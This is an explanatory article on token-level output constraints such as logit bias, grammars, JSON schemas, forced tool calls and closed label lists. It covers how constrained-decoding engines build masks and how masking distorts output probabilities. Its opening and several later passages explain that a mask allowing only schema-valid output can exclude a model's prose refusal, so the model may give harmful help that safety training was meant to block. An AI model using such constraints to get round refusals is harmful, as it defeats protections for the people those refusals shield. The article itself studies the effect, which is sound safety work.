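# Token-Level Output Constraints in Language Models and Their Effect on Safety Training

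## What are tokens, logits, refusals and structured outputs?

A token-level output constraint is a rule that limits which pieces of text a language model can write at each step of its reply. Developers use these rules to produce replies in a format that other software can read, such as a calendar entry with a name, a date and a list of guests. The companies that build language models also train them to decline harmful requests, and a model usually declines in ordinary prose. A rule that allows only a calendar entry may prevent the model from writing that refusal.

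### Writing one token at a time

A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of a word. A token can include a space. OpenAI's help page on tokens lists "time" and " time" (with a space in front) as separate tokens, each with its own number. The full set of tokens a model can use is its vocabulary.

At each step the model takes in the user's request and whatever it has written so far, and computes one raw score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities:

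$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Here $s_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a model had a vocabulary of only four tokens and had to continue the words "Once upon a". With invented logits, the calculation goes like this:

| Token | Logit $s$ | $e^s$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| " time" | 5 | 148.41 | 0.930 |
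| " midnight" | 2 | 7.39 | 0.046 |
| " hill" | 1 | 2.72 | 0.017 |
| " star" | 0 | 1.00 | 0.006 |

The exponential turns modest differences in score into large differences in probability. For example, " time" scores three points higher than " midnight", which makes it about twenty times as likely.

The generating program then picks a token. It can always take the most probable one, which is called greedy decoding, or draw one at random according to the probabilities, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature adjusts the probabilities used in sampling. The program divides every logit by the temperature before applying the softmax. At a temperature of 2, the probability of " time" in the example falls from 0.93 to 0.69, and as the temperature approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding. The program appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the cycle until the model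 produces a token that marks the end or the reply reaches a length limit.

The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, a survey of generation methods, write it as

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

where $x$ is the request, $y_t$ is the token at step $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. They also point out that ordinary generation runs strictly left to right, so the program picks each token without knowing which ones will follow. A bad early choice stays in the text, and the model has to continue from it.

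### How a model learns to refuse

Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, teaches a model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. The model learns to refuse requests consistently only later, in safety training, which usually combines two methods.

In supervised fine-tuning, people pair example requests with the replies they want. For a harmful request, the wanted reply is a refusal, such as "I can't help with that." Training then adjusts the model to make each token of the reply more probable, given the request and the tokens before it. The penalty for each token is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave it. If the model gave the opening "I" a probability of 0.1, the penalty is 2.3; at 0.9 it is about 0.1. This is the same next-token prediction as in pretraining, but on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of texts.

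Preference training works with comparisons. People, or another model standing in for them, see two replies to one request and mark the better one. In the common version, developers fit a reward function $r(x,y)$ to these judgements, so that it gives higher scores to the kind of reply people chose, and then train the model to earn a high reward without moving too far from where it started. A penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, holds it back. Welleck and colleagues give the distribution that strikes this balance best:

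$$q(y \mid x) \propto p(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The symbol $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model starts with only two possible replies to a harmful request, a refusal with probability 0.2 and an answer with probability 0.8. Let the reward be 1 for the refusal and −1 for the answer, with $\beta$ at 0.5. The refusal's weight becomes $0.2 \times e^{2} = 1.48$ and the answer's $0.8 \times e^{-2} = 0.11$. After dividing by their sum, the refusal has probability 0.93 and the answer 0.07. The answer is now unlikely, but under this formula its probability can never reach zero as long as the reward is finite. Real preference training only approximates the formula, but it also moves probability from some replies to others.

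A refusal is a sequence of tokens like any other. If a model gives "I" a probability of 0.95 as the first token, " can't" 0.9 after that, and " help" 0.9 after both, it will open with those three tokens about 77% of the time. Providers can add safeguards outside the model, such as a filter that stops a reply partway, but a refusal learned in training is generated through the same logits and softmax as any other text.

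### Asking for a form and enforcing it

A program that reads a model's reply generally needs it in a fixed format. *Structured outputs*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, gives the example of a booking system that needs the number of passengers as an integer. Without enforcement, the model might supply the word "two", or the character "2" in quotation marks, and the booking code would fail on either. Most such systems exchange data in JSON, a plain-text notation of named fields and values, and describe the fields they expect in a schema. A fixed format matters more when a model acts as an agent, calling one piece of software after another. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, claims that in such systems following the format often matters more than the quality of the prose.

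The obvious way to get JSON is to ask for it in the prompt. The instruction becomes part of $x$ in the formula above and raises the probability of well-formed replies, but every other reply remains possible. A few examples in a prompt also cannot convey a very long list of permitted names. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes a task in which facts extracted from text must be expressed using 2.7 million permitted names from Wikidata, a public database.

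Constrained decoding enforces the form instead. At every step, a separate program works out which tokens could still lead to valid output (the next section explains how) and applies a mask, which sets the logits of all other tokens to minus infinity. Since $e^{-\infty}$ is zero, those tokens get probability zero, and the next token must come from the permitted set.

Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, compared prompting with masking on five small models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Each model did 14 tasks, first with the prompt alone and then with each of two masking tools. With the prompt alone, between 78.6% and 100% of a model's outputs fit the schema. With either masking tool, all of them did. The test is small (78.6% means that three of 14 outputs failed), but masking is designed to guarantee that outputs fit the schema. The guarantee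 doesn't cover the content of the values. One task required two function calls, a web search and an email, but the smallest model produced only the search, with or without a mask. The incomplete output was still valid because the schema accepted a single call.

Studies disagree on whether masking lowers output quality. *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026), a benchmark of data formats, found that enforcement helped weaker models, but the large model Hermes-4-405B fell from 92.5% correct on the first attempt with a plain JSON request to 35.0% with an enforced schema. It recovered to 100% after rounds of repair. The benchmark's explanation, that the constraint pushed the model away from what it would naturally generate, is plausible but was not tested there. *Constrained Decoding* (2026), by contrast, found that constrained decoding consistently beat unconstrained decoding when the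 prompt and the expected format matched the grammar. The theoretical argument is that the mask then removes only outputs that would have been wrong anyway. A refusal breaks that condition, because a refusal in prose is invalid JSON but may be the reply that safety training made most probable.

### From a bias to a closed list

Constraints differ greatly in how much they restrict the output. The loosest is a bias on single tokens, which OpenAI's *Class ChatCompletionCreateParams.LogitBias* describes as a number from −100 to 100 that the system adds to a token's logit before sampling. Adding $b$ multiplies the token's odds by $e^b$, so a bias of 5 makes them about 148 times higher. In the four-token example, a bias of −100 would push " time" below a probability of $10^{-42}$, though this is not quite a mask because the logit stays finite. Even when a token is blocked, the model can still express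 the same idea with other tokens. When OpenAI banned the token for "pot" in a recipe generator, the model could use "saucepan" instead.

A general grammar is a set of rules that defines which strings are valid, and it restricts the whole output. It can describe a programming language, any well-formed JSON or something as narrow as a timestamp. OpenAI's *Function calling* gives an example that allows only a month, a day, a year, the word "at" and an hour with AM or PM. A broad grammar, such as one that accepts any valid JSON, lets the model choose the fields and their contents.

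A schema with free-text fields settles more. It names the fields and gives each a type, and in OpenAI's version the model must fill every field, in the schema's order, and can add none of its own. Inside a field of type "string", however, it may write almost anything, including a sentence that declines the request. (OpenAI also lets a refusal leave the schema altogether and reports it in a field of its own.)

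A compulsory tool call makes the model call a piece of software, such as a weather service, when it might otherwise have answered in words. OpenAI and Anthropic have both offered a setting that requires the model to call at least one tool and another that requires it to call a particular tool. With either setting, the reply cannot consist of prose alone. The tool's arguments may still contain free text, however, and they may not match the schema unless the developer also turns on strict schema checking.

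The tightest constraint is a closed list of labels, which programmers call an enum. In a weather request, for example, the field "unit" might allow only "celsius" and "fahrenheit". The model can only pick a label from the list, so it cannot explain, qualify or decline unless the list includes a label for that.

### How a prefill differs from a mask

People easily confuse these with prefilling, another way to steer a reply. A prefill is text that a developer places at the start of the model's reply, and which the model must continue. Anthropic's *API usage primer for Claude* gives a quiz question about the Latin name for ants, with three options, and prefills "The answer is (". The most natural next token is then a letter, but every token in the vocabulary keeps whatever probability the model gives it. A mask would instead remove some of the options for the next token, without changing the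 text that the model continues from.

| Constraint | What the model can still write | Difference from a prefill |
|---|---|---|
| Bias on single tokens | Nearly anything, in other words | Shifts scores at every step and supplies no text |
| General grammar | Any string that fits the rules | Stays in force until the end of the reply |
| Schema with free-text fields | Almost any text inside the fields | Fixes field names throughout, where a prefill fixes only the opening |
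| Compulsory tool call | Arguments for the tool | Depends on the provider: Anthropic uses a prefill to force the call |
| Closed list of labels | One label from the list | Rules out every other answer, where a prefill only makes some likelier |

Forced tool calls are hard to classify neatly. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, the system forces a call by prefilling the model's message, so the model writes no explanation first, even if the user asked for one. The model also skips its usual reasoning step. Anthropic has been withdrawing both developer prefills and forced tool calls. Claude models from version 4.6 on do not accept a developer's prefill, and several of the newest, including Claude Opus 5.5, also reject forced tool calls.

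Masks and prefills can also have the same effect. Welleck and colleagues note that when a grammar permits only one next token, a program can insert it without running the model. A schema that requires every reply to open with the same bracket and field name therefore leaves the model where a prefill of those characters would. The difference is that the mask continues to restrict the tokens that follow.

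Constrained output can go wrong even in harmless cases. In a mode that enforces valid JSON but no particular schema, OpenAI requires developers to also ask for JSON in the prompt, because otherwise the model may produce blank space until it hits the length limit. JSON permits blank space between the parts of a document, so the mask allows it. OpenAI also warns that a model may fill a schema with invented values if the input is unrelated to the fields. In Chavan's test, one model under a mask made both required calls with every parameter present, but the body of the email it wrote was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

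In each case the output had the required form but was useless. When the request is harmful, however, the mask may exclude a refusal, and the model may instead give the help that safety training was meant to prevent. A model's preferred reply is the one it would most probably give without a mask. What does a model write when the mask excludes its preferred reply?

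## How does a schema become a list of permitted tokens?

When a mask excludes a model's preferred reply, what the model writes instead depends on which tokens remain. The constrained-decoding engine, the program that builds the mask, determines these tokens from the schema and the text written so far, without using the meaning of the user's request.

### The loop

Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, a benchmark of constrained-decoding engines, set out the standard procedure. Before generation starts, the engine compiles the schema, which means that it turns the schema into a form it can check quickly. The system then repeats the same steps for every token:

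1. The engine updates the parser's state, its record of where the text stands in the grammar (for example, inside the second field, just after the opening quotation mark).
2. From that state, it finds every token that could come next and builds the mask.
3. The model computes its logits as usual.
4. The generating program applies the mask and samples a token from the permitted set.
5. If that token marks the end of the output, generation stops. Otherwise the program appends it to the text and returns to step 1.

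Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, give the exact test for step 2. Let $V$ be the vocabulary, $L$ the set of all complete, valid outputs and $u$ the text so far. Apart from the token that ends the output, the permitted set is

$$A(u) = \{\, v \in V : uvw \in L \text{ for some string } w \,\}$$

A token $v$ is permitted if at least one valid ending $w$ remains after it, even if the model gives that ending a very low probability. This is why masking can distort the probabilities of whole replies. Alpay and Senturk also prove that two grammars describing the same set of outputs give the same permitted set at every step. How a grammar is written therefore doesn't affect a correct mask, but it can greatly affect speed. They compare two grammars that accept any string of a's and b's. If the engine keeps track of every way to parse the text, the work per token stays constant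 with one grammar and grows with the square of the text's length with the other.

The loop is designed for models that write from left to right. Diffusion language models fill in many positions at once. *DConstrain* (2026) explains that a yes-or-no list of tokens is not enough for these models, because the engine also has to track where each candidate token would lead.

### A field that allows only "yes" or "no"

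Many engines first turn a schema into a regular expression, a compact pattern that describes a set of strings. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the next steps, in which the engine converts the regular expression into a finite automaton and stores one mask for each of the automaton's states. A finite automaton has a fixed number of states and a table that gives the next state for each character it reads. Some states are accepting, meaning the text is complete if it stops there.

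Suppose a user asks whether the library is open on Sunday, and the schema requires an object with a single field, "answer", whose value must be "yes" or "no". If the engine allows no optional spaces, only two outputs are valid: `{"answer":"yes"}` and `{"answer":"no"}`. The automaton for them needs 18 states, one for each point the text can reach, and its two branches rejoin after "yes" or "no".

Let the model have a vocabulary of eleven tokens: `{"`, `answer`, `":"`, `yes`, `y`, `es`, `no`, `not`, `"}`, `Perhaps` and an end token. If it chooses "yes", generation runs like this:

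| Text so far | Permitted set | Example of a banned token |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | `{"` | `Perhaps`, which cannot open an object |
| `{"` | `answer` | `yes`, which is not the field's name |
| `{"answer` | `":"` | `"}`, which would leave the field without a value |
| `{"answer":"` | `yes`, `y`, `no` | `not`, which runs on past "no" |
| `{"answer":"yes` | `"}` | The end token, because the object is still open |
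| `{"answer":"yes"}` | The end token | Everything else, because the object is complete |

The model has a real choice only at the fourth step. A model that would have opened with `Perhaps` must begin an object instead, and when it reaches the value, it can only pick an answer.

*Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) defines a valid token as one that leads to a live state, meaning a state from which the automaton can still reach an accepting state. The token `not` is invalid because the automaton has no transition for a "t" after "no". The token `y` is valid because "es" can still follow, and if the model picks `y`, the only token permitted next is `es`.

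A finite automaton can handle any closed list of labels, since a finite number of strings needs only a finite number of states. It can also handle any regular expression, including one that matches numbers of any length. Willard and Louf (2023), in *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models*, used this fact to build Outlines, an open-source engine. Earlier engines tested the whole vocabulary at every step, whereas Outlines tests each token from each state before generation begins and stores the tokens that work. During generation, it looks up the list for the current state, and the average look-up time does not grow with the vocabulary.

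In one demonstration, GPT-2, a small early model, was asked for the birth year of the linguist Noam Chomsky. Without a constraint, it gave a rambling answer about a birth near Paris "in about 1895". With a pattern that allowed only a year beginning with 19, it answered 1952, but the correct year is 1928.

### Why nested structures need a stack

JSON allows lists inside lists to any depth, so an engine has to track how many brackets are still open. A finite automaton can do this only up to a maximum depth, however many states it has. With 18 states, for example, it can distinguish at most 18 depths. If it reads 19 texts, each with a different number of opening brackets, at least two must lead to the same state. The automaton then accepts the same closing brackets for both, which must be wrong for at least one of them.

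A pushdown automaton solves this with a stack, a list that grows and shrinks only at the top. When the text enters a nested element, the automaton puts a return point on the stack. When the element ends, it removes that return point and continues from there. For example, the token `]` can follow both `["a"` and `[["a"`, because in each the parser has just read a string inside a list. The token `]]` can follow only `[["a"`, where an outer list is still open. The engine has to look further down the stack to check for that outer list.

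A schema for a comment thread, where each reply can contain further replies of the same kind, needs a stack because the nesting can go to any depth. If a schema fixes the depth, a regular expression can spell out each level instead.

The stack rules out a simple table with one mask per state, because the number of possible stacks is infinite. Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *XGrammar*, found that most tokens can be checked against the top of the stack alone. Their engine, also called XGrammar, checks those tokens in advance and leaves the rest, such as `]]`, until generation. With the vocabulary of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, and a grammar for general JSON, only 1,134 of about 128,000 tokens needed the later check. Dong and colleagues cut that number to 120 by working out in advance what can follow each grammar rule.

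### Tokens do not line up with the grammar

The grammar describes characters, but the model generates tokens, whose boundaries often don't match those of the grammar's elements. In the library example, the token `":"` covers three elements: it closes the field's name, adds the colon and opens the value. A token can also stop partway through an element. Willard and Louf point out that in a Python program, the letters "de" may begin the keyword "def" or a name such as "default", so the engine has to allow for both.

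Some tokens contain only part of a character. An emoji usually takes four bytes, which a model may produce in separate tokens. XGrammar handles such tokens by running its automaton on bytes. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*, traced some of the few errors in their engine to a component built on the assumption that every character fits inside one token.

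The same text can also correspond to several sequences of tokens. The mask permits both `yes` and `y` followed by `es`, because both spell a valid value. But the model usually saw the word as a single token in training, so its predictions after an unusual split may be worse. Banning a token can also lead a model to write text it would rarely write otherwise. Geng and colleagues describe a hypothetical model about to write "89,000" in a field that accepts only digits. The mask blocks the comma after "89", and the model may continue to "890000" instead of "89000".

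Token healing fixes a related problem that arises when a program supplies part of the text. Suppose a template ends with `{"answer":` and the model must add the value. A model that normally writes `":"` as one token rarely encountered a quotation mark directly after the shorter token `":` in training, so it may give the opening quotation mark too low a probability. Healing removes the template's last token and lets the model generate a replacement, allowing only tokens consistent with the removed characters. The model can then use `":"`, and the visible text stays the same.

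### When the output may end

The end token adds no text, so it has its own rule. Alpay and Senturk permit it only when the text so far is a complete, valid output. In the library example, that happens only after the closing brace. If a grammar requires a bare whole number, both the end token and further digits are permitted after "4", and the model's probabilities determine whether the number ends there.

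Because of this rule, every output that stops with the end token is valid, as Alpay and Senturk prove. The guarantee doesn't cover output cut off by a length limit, as can happen with the endless blank space that OpenAI warns about, so the object may be incomplete.

### Three engines compared

Outlines, XGrammar and llguidance differ mainly in how much of the work they do before generation. Microsoft Research's llguidance, the engine behind a larger tool named Guidance, splits the text into units such as strings and numbers. It then applies an Earley parser, which tracks every grammar rule the text might be following. According to the project's website, the parser takes part in only 0.1% to 1% of token checks. The engine also arranges the vocabulary as a tree in which tokens with the same opening characters share a branch, so it can discard a whole branch at once if the opening is invalid.

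| Engine | Method | Work before generation | Work at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlines | Finite automaton built from a regular expression | Lists the valid tokens for every state | Looks up the list |
| XGrammar | Pushdown automaton over bytes (an Earley parser in newer versions) | Decides about tokens that depend only on the top of the stack | Looks up those decisions and checks the remaining tokens |
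| llguidance | Splitter and Earley parser | Very little | Searches the tree of tokens |

Geng and colleagues built JSONSchemaBench to compare such engines on real-world schemas. Its 9,558 schemas fall into ten collections, which include function calls, settings for the server software Kubernetes, and schemas from public GitHub code sorted by number of fields. They tested Guidance, Outlines, XGrammar and llama.cpp (a program for running open models), as well as the structured-output services of OpenAI and Google's Gemini. Guidance came first on most measures, but the project that develops it also publishes the benchmark, so this is weaker evidence than the same result from an independent group.

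### Speed

On the function-call schemas, Llama 3.1 8B took 15.4 milliseconds per token without a constraint, about 30 with llama.cpp's engine or Outlines, and 6.4 with Guidance. Guidance was faster than unconstrained generation because it inserts forced tokens without running the model. Outlines also needed about 3.5 seconds to compile a schema, while llama.cpp and Guidance needed 0.05 seconds or less. XGrammar could not run on the same software. In a separate comparison, it took 66.8 milliseconds per token and Guidance took 36.9.

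The rankings vary across newer measurements. Dong and colleagues reported that XGrammar built a mask for a JSON schema in under 40 microseconds (a microsecond is a thousandth of a millisecond). Li and colleagues timed a later version on 1,000 schemas from MaskBench, an extension of JSONSchemaBench, and got about 26,000 microseconds with the vocabulary of Llama 3, compared with 73 microseconds for llguidance. Their own method, which works out every possible mask in advance, took 2.3 microseconds after about 28 seconds of preparation for each schema. In *XGrammar-2*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), a team that includes three of XGrammar's original authors, tested a redesign of XGrammar on formats for tool calls. In these tests, llguidance needed about 250 microseconds in one format and more than 1,000 microseconds in another. XGrammar-2 compiled its grammars in about 10 milliseconds, compared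 with more than 1,000 milliseconds for the original XGrammar.

In each of these papers, the engine with the closest ties to the paper's own team performs best. The schemas, software versions and hardware also differ, so we can't tell from the figures which engine is fastest. But masking can add little time. In one of Dong and colleagues' tests, turning on XGrammar raised the time per token from 6.2 to 6.3 milliseconds. The increase was small partly because the processor builds the mask while the graphics chip runs the model.

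### Coverage

An engine can enforce a schema only if it supports the features that the schema uses. To measure this support, Geng and colleagues generated one output per schema, using Llama 3.2 1B for the open engines. They counted a schema as covered if the engine accepted it and the output matched it. They allowed up to 40 seconds for compiling each schema and another 40 for generating the output.

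| System | Function calls | GitHub, 10–30 fields | GitHub, 100–500 fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without a mask | 90% | 65% | 13% |
| Guidance | 96% | 86% | 41% |
| llama.cpp | 95% | 75% | 39% |
| XGrammar | 93% | 79% | 28% |
| Outlines | 95% | 59% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 29% | 9% |

The figures for OpenAI come from a different model, so they are not directly comparable with the others. OpenAI's service accepted only 9% of the largest schemas in the table, but every output for the schemas it accepted was valid. XGrammar accepted 69% of the largest schemas, and fewer than half of the resulting outputs were valid. Outlines failed mostly by timing out.

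Geng and colleagues then used the official test suite for JSON Schema, which has 45 categories of features. XGrammar let through at least one invalid output in 38 categories, and Guidance in one. XGrammar blocked valid outputs in five categories, Guidance in seven, Outlines in 16 and llama.cpp in 18. Engines can therefore produce different masks from the same schema, though in theory the masks should be identical. A mask may be looser than the schema a developer wrote, or so tight that it removes a reply the schema was meant to allow.

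### Quality

Geng and colleagues also gave Llama 3.1 8B three reasoning tasks, with and without a mask. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, accuracy was 80.1% without a mask and between 81.6% and 83.8% with one, depending on the engine. On the other two tasks, joining the last letters of names and tracking objects as people swap them, masks raised accuracy by up to 3.3 percentage points, and no engine lowered it. Guidance had the highest accuracy on all three tasks. Geng and colleagues suggest that token healing may be the reason, but they did not test it separately.

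The 2026 study of parser stack classification found larger gains on very small models. It used 99 requests for JSON that had to match a reference answer exactly. Gemma 3 270M, a Google model with 270 million parameters, got 28.3% right on the first attempt without a mask, 29.3% with a grammar for general JSON and 56.6% with the specific schema. For Llama 3.2 1B, the figures were 55.6%, 56.6% and 68.7%. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from enforcing the right fields and types rather than correct JSON punctuation. Every request had a correct answer that fit the schema, so the study did not test what happens when the best reply does not fit it.

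### Applying the mask only after reasoning

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and a mask that starts with the first token can prevent this. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a strong constraint can remove not only invalid actions but also the deliberation that leads to a correct one. One remedy is to put the reasoning inside the schema, as in the three tasks above, where each output had a free-text "reasoning" field before the answer field.

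Another remedy is to leave the reasoning outside the constraint. XGrammar-2 does this with a grammar rule that Li and colleagues call TagDispatch. The engine accepts ordinary text at first but checks for certain tags, such as one that opens a call to a weather tool. When the model writes one of these tags, the engine switches to that tag's grammar and masks every token that would break it. Once the tool's arguments are complete, the engine accepts ordinary text again. Some response formats, including OpenAI's Harmony, also use tags to separate a reasoning channel from an output channel, so a developer can leave the reasoning unconstrained and apply the schema only to the output.

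With this arrangement, a model could generate several sentences about the library's opening hours, ending with "I don't know the hours." Those sentences become part of the context, so they affect the logits of the answer. They don't change the permitted set, which after `{"answer":"` is still `yes`, `y` and `no`.

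## How does masking change the model's probabilities?

In the library example, the mask leaves only `yes`, `y` and `no` after `{"answer":"`. The model rarely gives these tokens all of its probability, so the program has to redistribute the banned tokens' probability among the allowed ones. This is simple at a single step, but repeating it at every step can make some outputs far more likely than they would be without the mask.

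### A single step

Let $p(v \mid u)$ be the probability the model gives token $v$ after the text $u$, and let $A(u)$ be the permitted set. The total probability of the permitted tokens is

$$Z(u) = \sum_{w \in A(u)} p(w \mid u)$$

After masking, each permitted token has the probability

$$q(v \mid u) = \frac{p(v \mid u)}{Z(u)}$$

and every other token has probability zero. The formula follows from the softmax. The mask doesn't alter the logits of the permitted tokens, so only the denominator shrinks.

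Suppose the model would rather hedge about the library's hours:

| Token | Before the mask | After the mask |
|---|---|---|
| `Perhaps` | 0.90 | 0 |
| `yes` | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| `no` | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| `y` | 0.01 | 0.10 |

Here $Z$ is 0.10, so every permitted token becomes ten times as likely. The ratios between them stay the same whatever share of probability the mask removes, so `yes` is twice as likely as `no` both before and after. A model that never hedged, and gave the three tokens 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 from the start, would have the same probabilities after masking, so nobody could tell from the answers alone which model had produced them.

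The KL divergence of the masked distribution from the original is $-\ln Z$. It is 2.3 in this example, and would be 0.01 if the permitted tokens had 99% of the probability. No other distribution over the permitted tokens has a smaller divergence from the original, so by this measure a mask makes the smallest change the constraint allows at a single step. With greedy decoding, a mask changes the choice only if it bans the model's most probable token.

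### A whole output

There are two ways to restrict a model to valid outputs, and they generally give different probabilities. One is to let the model write freely, discard every invalid output and keep the rest. This is called rejection sampling, and it produces the model's own distribution conditioned on validity. If $L$ is the set of valid outputs, a valid output $y$ has the probability

$$p(y \mid L) = \frac{p(y)}{\sum_{y' \in L} p(y')}$$

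The denominator is the same for every output, so the ratios between whole outputs stay as they were.

The other way is masking, which divides by a new $Z$ at every step:

$$q(y) = \frac{p(y)}{\prod_t Z(y_{<t})}$$

Masking divides each allowed token's probability by the total probability of all allowed tokens at that step, and this total depends on the tokens generated so far. If the mask removes 99% of the probability at one step, that step multiplies the output's probability by 100. The probabilities of valid outputs without such steps are not increased in this way. Masking therefore favours outputs that begin with tokens the model gives high probability and continue with tokens it would normally give low probability.

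*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with an example adapted from Park and colleagues' 2024 work on grammar-aligned decoding. A model writes five bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, so each of the 32 possible strings has probability 1/32. The grammar accepts 00000 and the 16 strings that start with 1. Under rejection sampling, each of these 17 valid strings has probability 1/17.

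The mask permits both bits at the first step, so the model writes 0 half of the time. If it does, the mask permits only 0 at each remaining step, and the output has to be 00000. That string therefore has probability 1/2, and the other 16 strings have probability 1/32 each. The formula for $q(y)$ gives the same answer for 00000, because the mask removes half of the probability at each of the last four steps, which multiplies the string's original probability of 1/32 by 16.

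### Weighting tokens by the chance of a valid ending

Masking goes wrong in this example because it treats 0 and 1 alike at the first step, although a 0 will probably lead to an invalid string and a 1 cannot. The exact correction multiplies each permitted token's probability by the chance that the model, writing freely from there, would reach a valid ending. Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, call this chance future validity and write it as $\Phi$. The corrected probability is

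$$p(v \mid u, L) = \frac{p(v \mid u)\,\Phi(v \mid u)}{\sum_{w \in A(u)} p(w \mid u)\,\Phi(w \mid u)}$$

For the first bit, the calculation is:

| First bit | Model's probability | Chance of a valid ending | Product | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/16 | 1/32 | 1/17 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 16/32 | 16/17 |

No correction is needed after the first bit, because every string that starts with 1 is valid and only one string that starts with 0 is valid. Nie and colleagues prove that masking matches the exact distribution at a step only when $\Phi$ is the same for every permitted token.

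The two distributions can differ even when each token has the same number of valid endings. Alpay and Senturk give a language with two valid outputs, "a" and "ba". Their model starts with "a" 60% of the time and "b" 40% of the time. After "a" it stops with probability 0.1, and after "b" it writes the required "a" with probability 0.01. Masking produces "ba" 40% of the time. Without masking, the model would produce the complete output "a" with probability 0.06 and "ba" with probability 0.004, so the exact share of "ba" among valid outputs is only about 6%.

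*AdapTrack* (Li, Li et al., 2025) shows the same effect in real code. In its example, a programmer using PyTorch 2.0, a machine-learning library, wants the rank of a matrix. The function the model rates most probable, `matrix_rank`, no longer exists in that version, but the second most probable, `linalg.matrix_rank`, does exist and would be correct.

| Function | Exists in version 2.0 | Without a mask | With a mask |
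|---|---|---|---|
| `matrix_rank` | No | 57.44% | 0% |
| `linalg.matrix_rank` | Yes | 19.21% | 20.12% |
| `matrix_power` | Yes | 0.20% | 57.70% |

The mask has to permit the token `matrix` because some existing functions start with it, and the model chooses that token about 60% of the time. After `matrix_`, the model gives `rank` a probability of 99.59%, but the mask bans it. Renormalizing divides the permitted tokens' probabilities by their small total, which makes each one more than 240 times as likely, and `power` gets most of the probability. The exact correction would reduce the probability of starting with `matrix` from about 60% to 0.55%.

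Matching the exact distribution makes the output faithful to the model, but the answer can still be wrong. Suppose a model gives `yes` and `no` equal probability in the library example. It closes the string right after `yes` 90% of the time, but right after `no` only 30% of the time, because it usually adds an exception for holidays. The correction then raises the probability of `yes` to 75%, even though the model's original probabilities favored neither answer. The exact distribution also excludes everything outside the schema, so it can't restore a refusal that the schema doesn't allow.

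### How large the difference can be

Nie and colleagues measured the difference with Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on small JSON languages with 3 to 24 valid outputs each. They used the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of outputs. It can range from 0 to 1, and it is 0.44 in the 17-string example. On the JSON languages, it ranged from 0.17 to 0.68.

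For strings of 16 balanced brackets, nested at most three deep, the distance was 0.996. Without constraints, the model had about a one in ten million chance of producing a valid string. Few developers need strings like these, but the differences were also large for the JSON languages, which are closer to everyday use.

### What a correction costs

Computing $\Phi$ exactly means adding up the probabilities of all valid endings, which is possible when the list of outputs is short. Nie and colleagues did this for finite JSON languages with up to 2,000 outputs and reduced the distance to zero, apart from rounding. They also prove that the problem is #P-hard for grammars with unlimited nesting, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Practical methods therefore estimate $\Phi$ or avoid computing it.

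Rejection sampling avoids this distortion, but the number of attempts has no upper limit. If the model has a one in ten million chance of producing a valid output, rejection sampling would need about ten million attempts for each one.

ASAp, the method Park and colleagues proposed, repeatedly generates outputs with a mask, records how much probability led to dead ends, and lowers the probability of those paths in later outputs. Its estimates improve with every sample, so the first outputs are the least accurate. Other methods in this family work on several partial outputs at once or repeatedly revise a finished one.

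AdapTrack makes corrections within a single output. When the mask removes a large share of probability, it recalculates the probabilities of the earlier tokens and may go back and replace one. In the PyTorch example, it would have about a 0.9% chance (0.55 divided by 60.46) of keeping `matrix`. Otherwise, it would choose a different start, most likely the one that leads to `linalg.matrix_rank`.

Li and colleagues tested their method, AdapTrack, on 419 functions of the TensorFlow library that are available in version 2 only under a longer name. The prompt did not state the version, but the mask allowed only names that exist in version 2. DeepSeek Coder 6.7B, an open coding model, gave the right name on the first attempt in 6.0% of cases without a mask, 11.0% with one and 50.6% with AdapTrack. This dataset was built to provoke the problem. On 1,000 real files from GitHub, the figures were 18.9%,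 31.1% and 41.9%.

Learning the correction in advance takes less computation. Özgü and colleagues' method, SHIM, starts with 1,000 outputs that the model writes freely for a given grammar. A small statistical model then learns to predict whether an output will end up valid, using the next token and the engine's record of where the text stands in the grammar. During generation, the program adds the logarithm of this prediction to the logit of each permitted token. They tested SHIM with Mistral-7B-Instruct on 14 grammars for formulas about binary numbers. The table gives averages over these grammars, and a lower KL divergence means the method came closer to the exact distribution.

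| Method | KL divergence | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|
| Masking alone | 0.165 | 2.97 |
| ASAp | 0.351 | 16.62 |
| SHIM, next token only | 0.129 | 2.45 |
| SHIM, with the engine's record | 0.038 | 2.52 |

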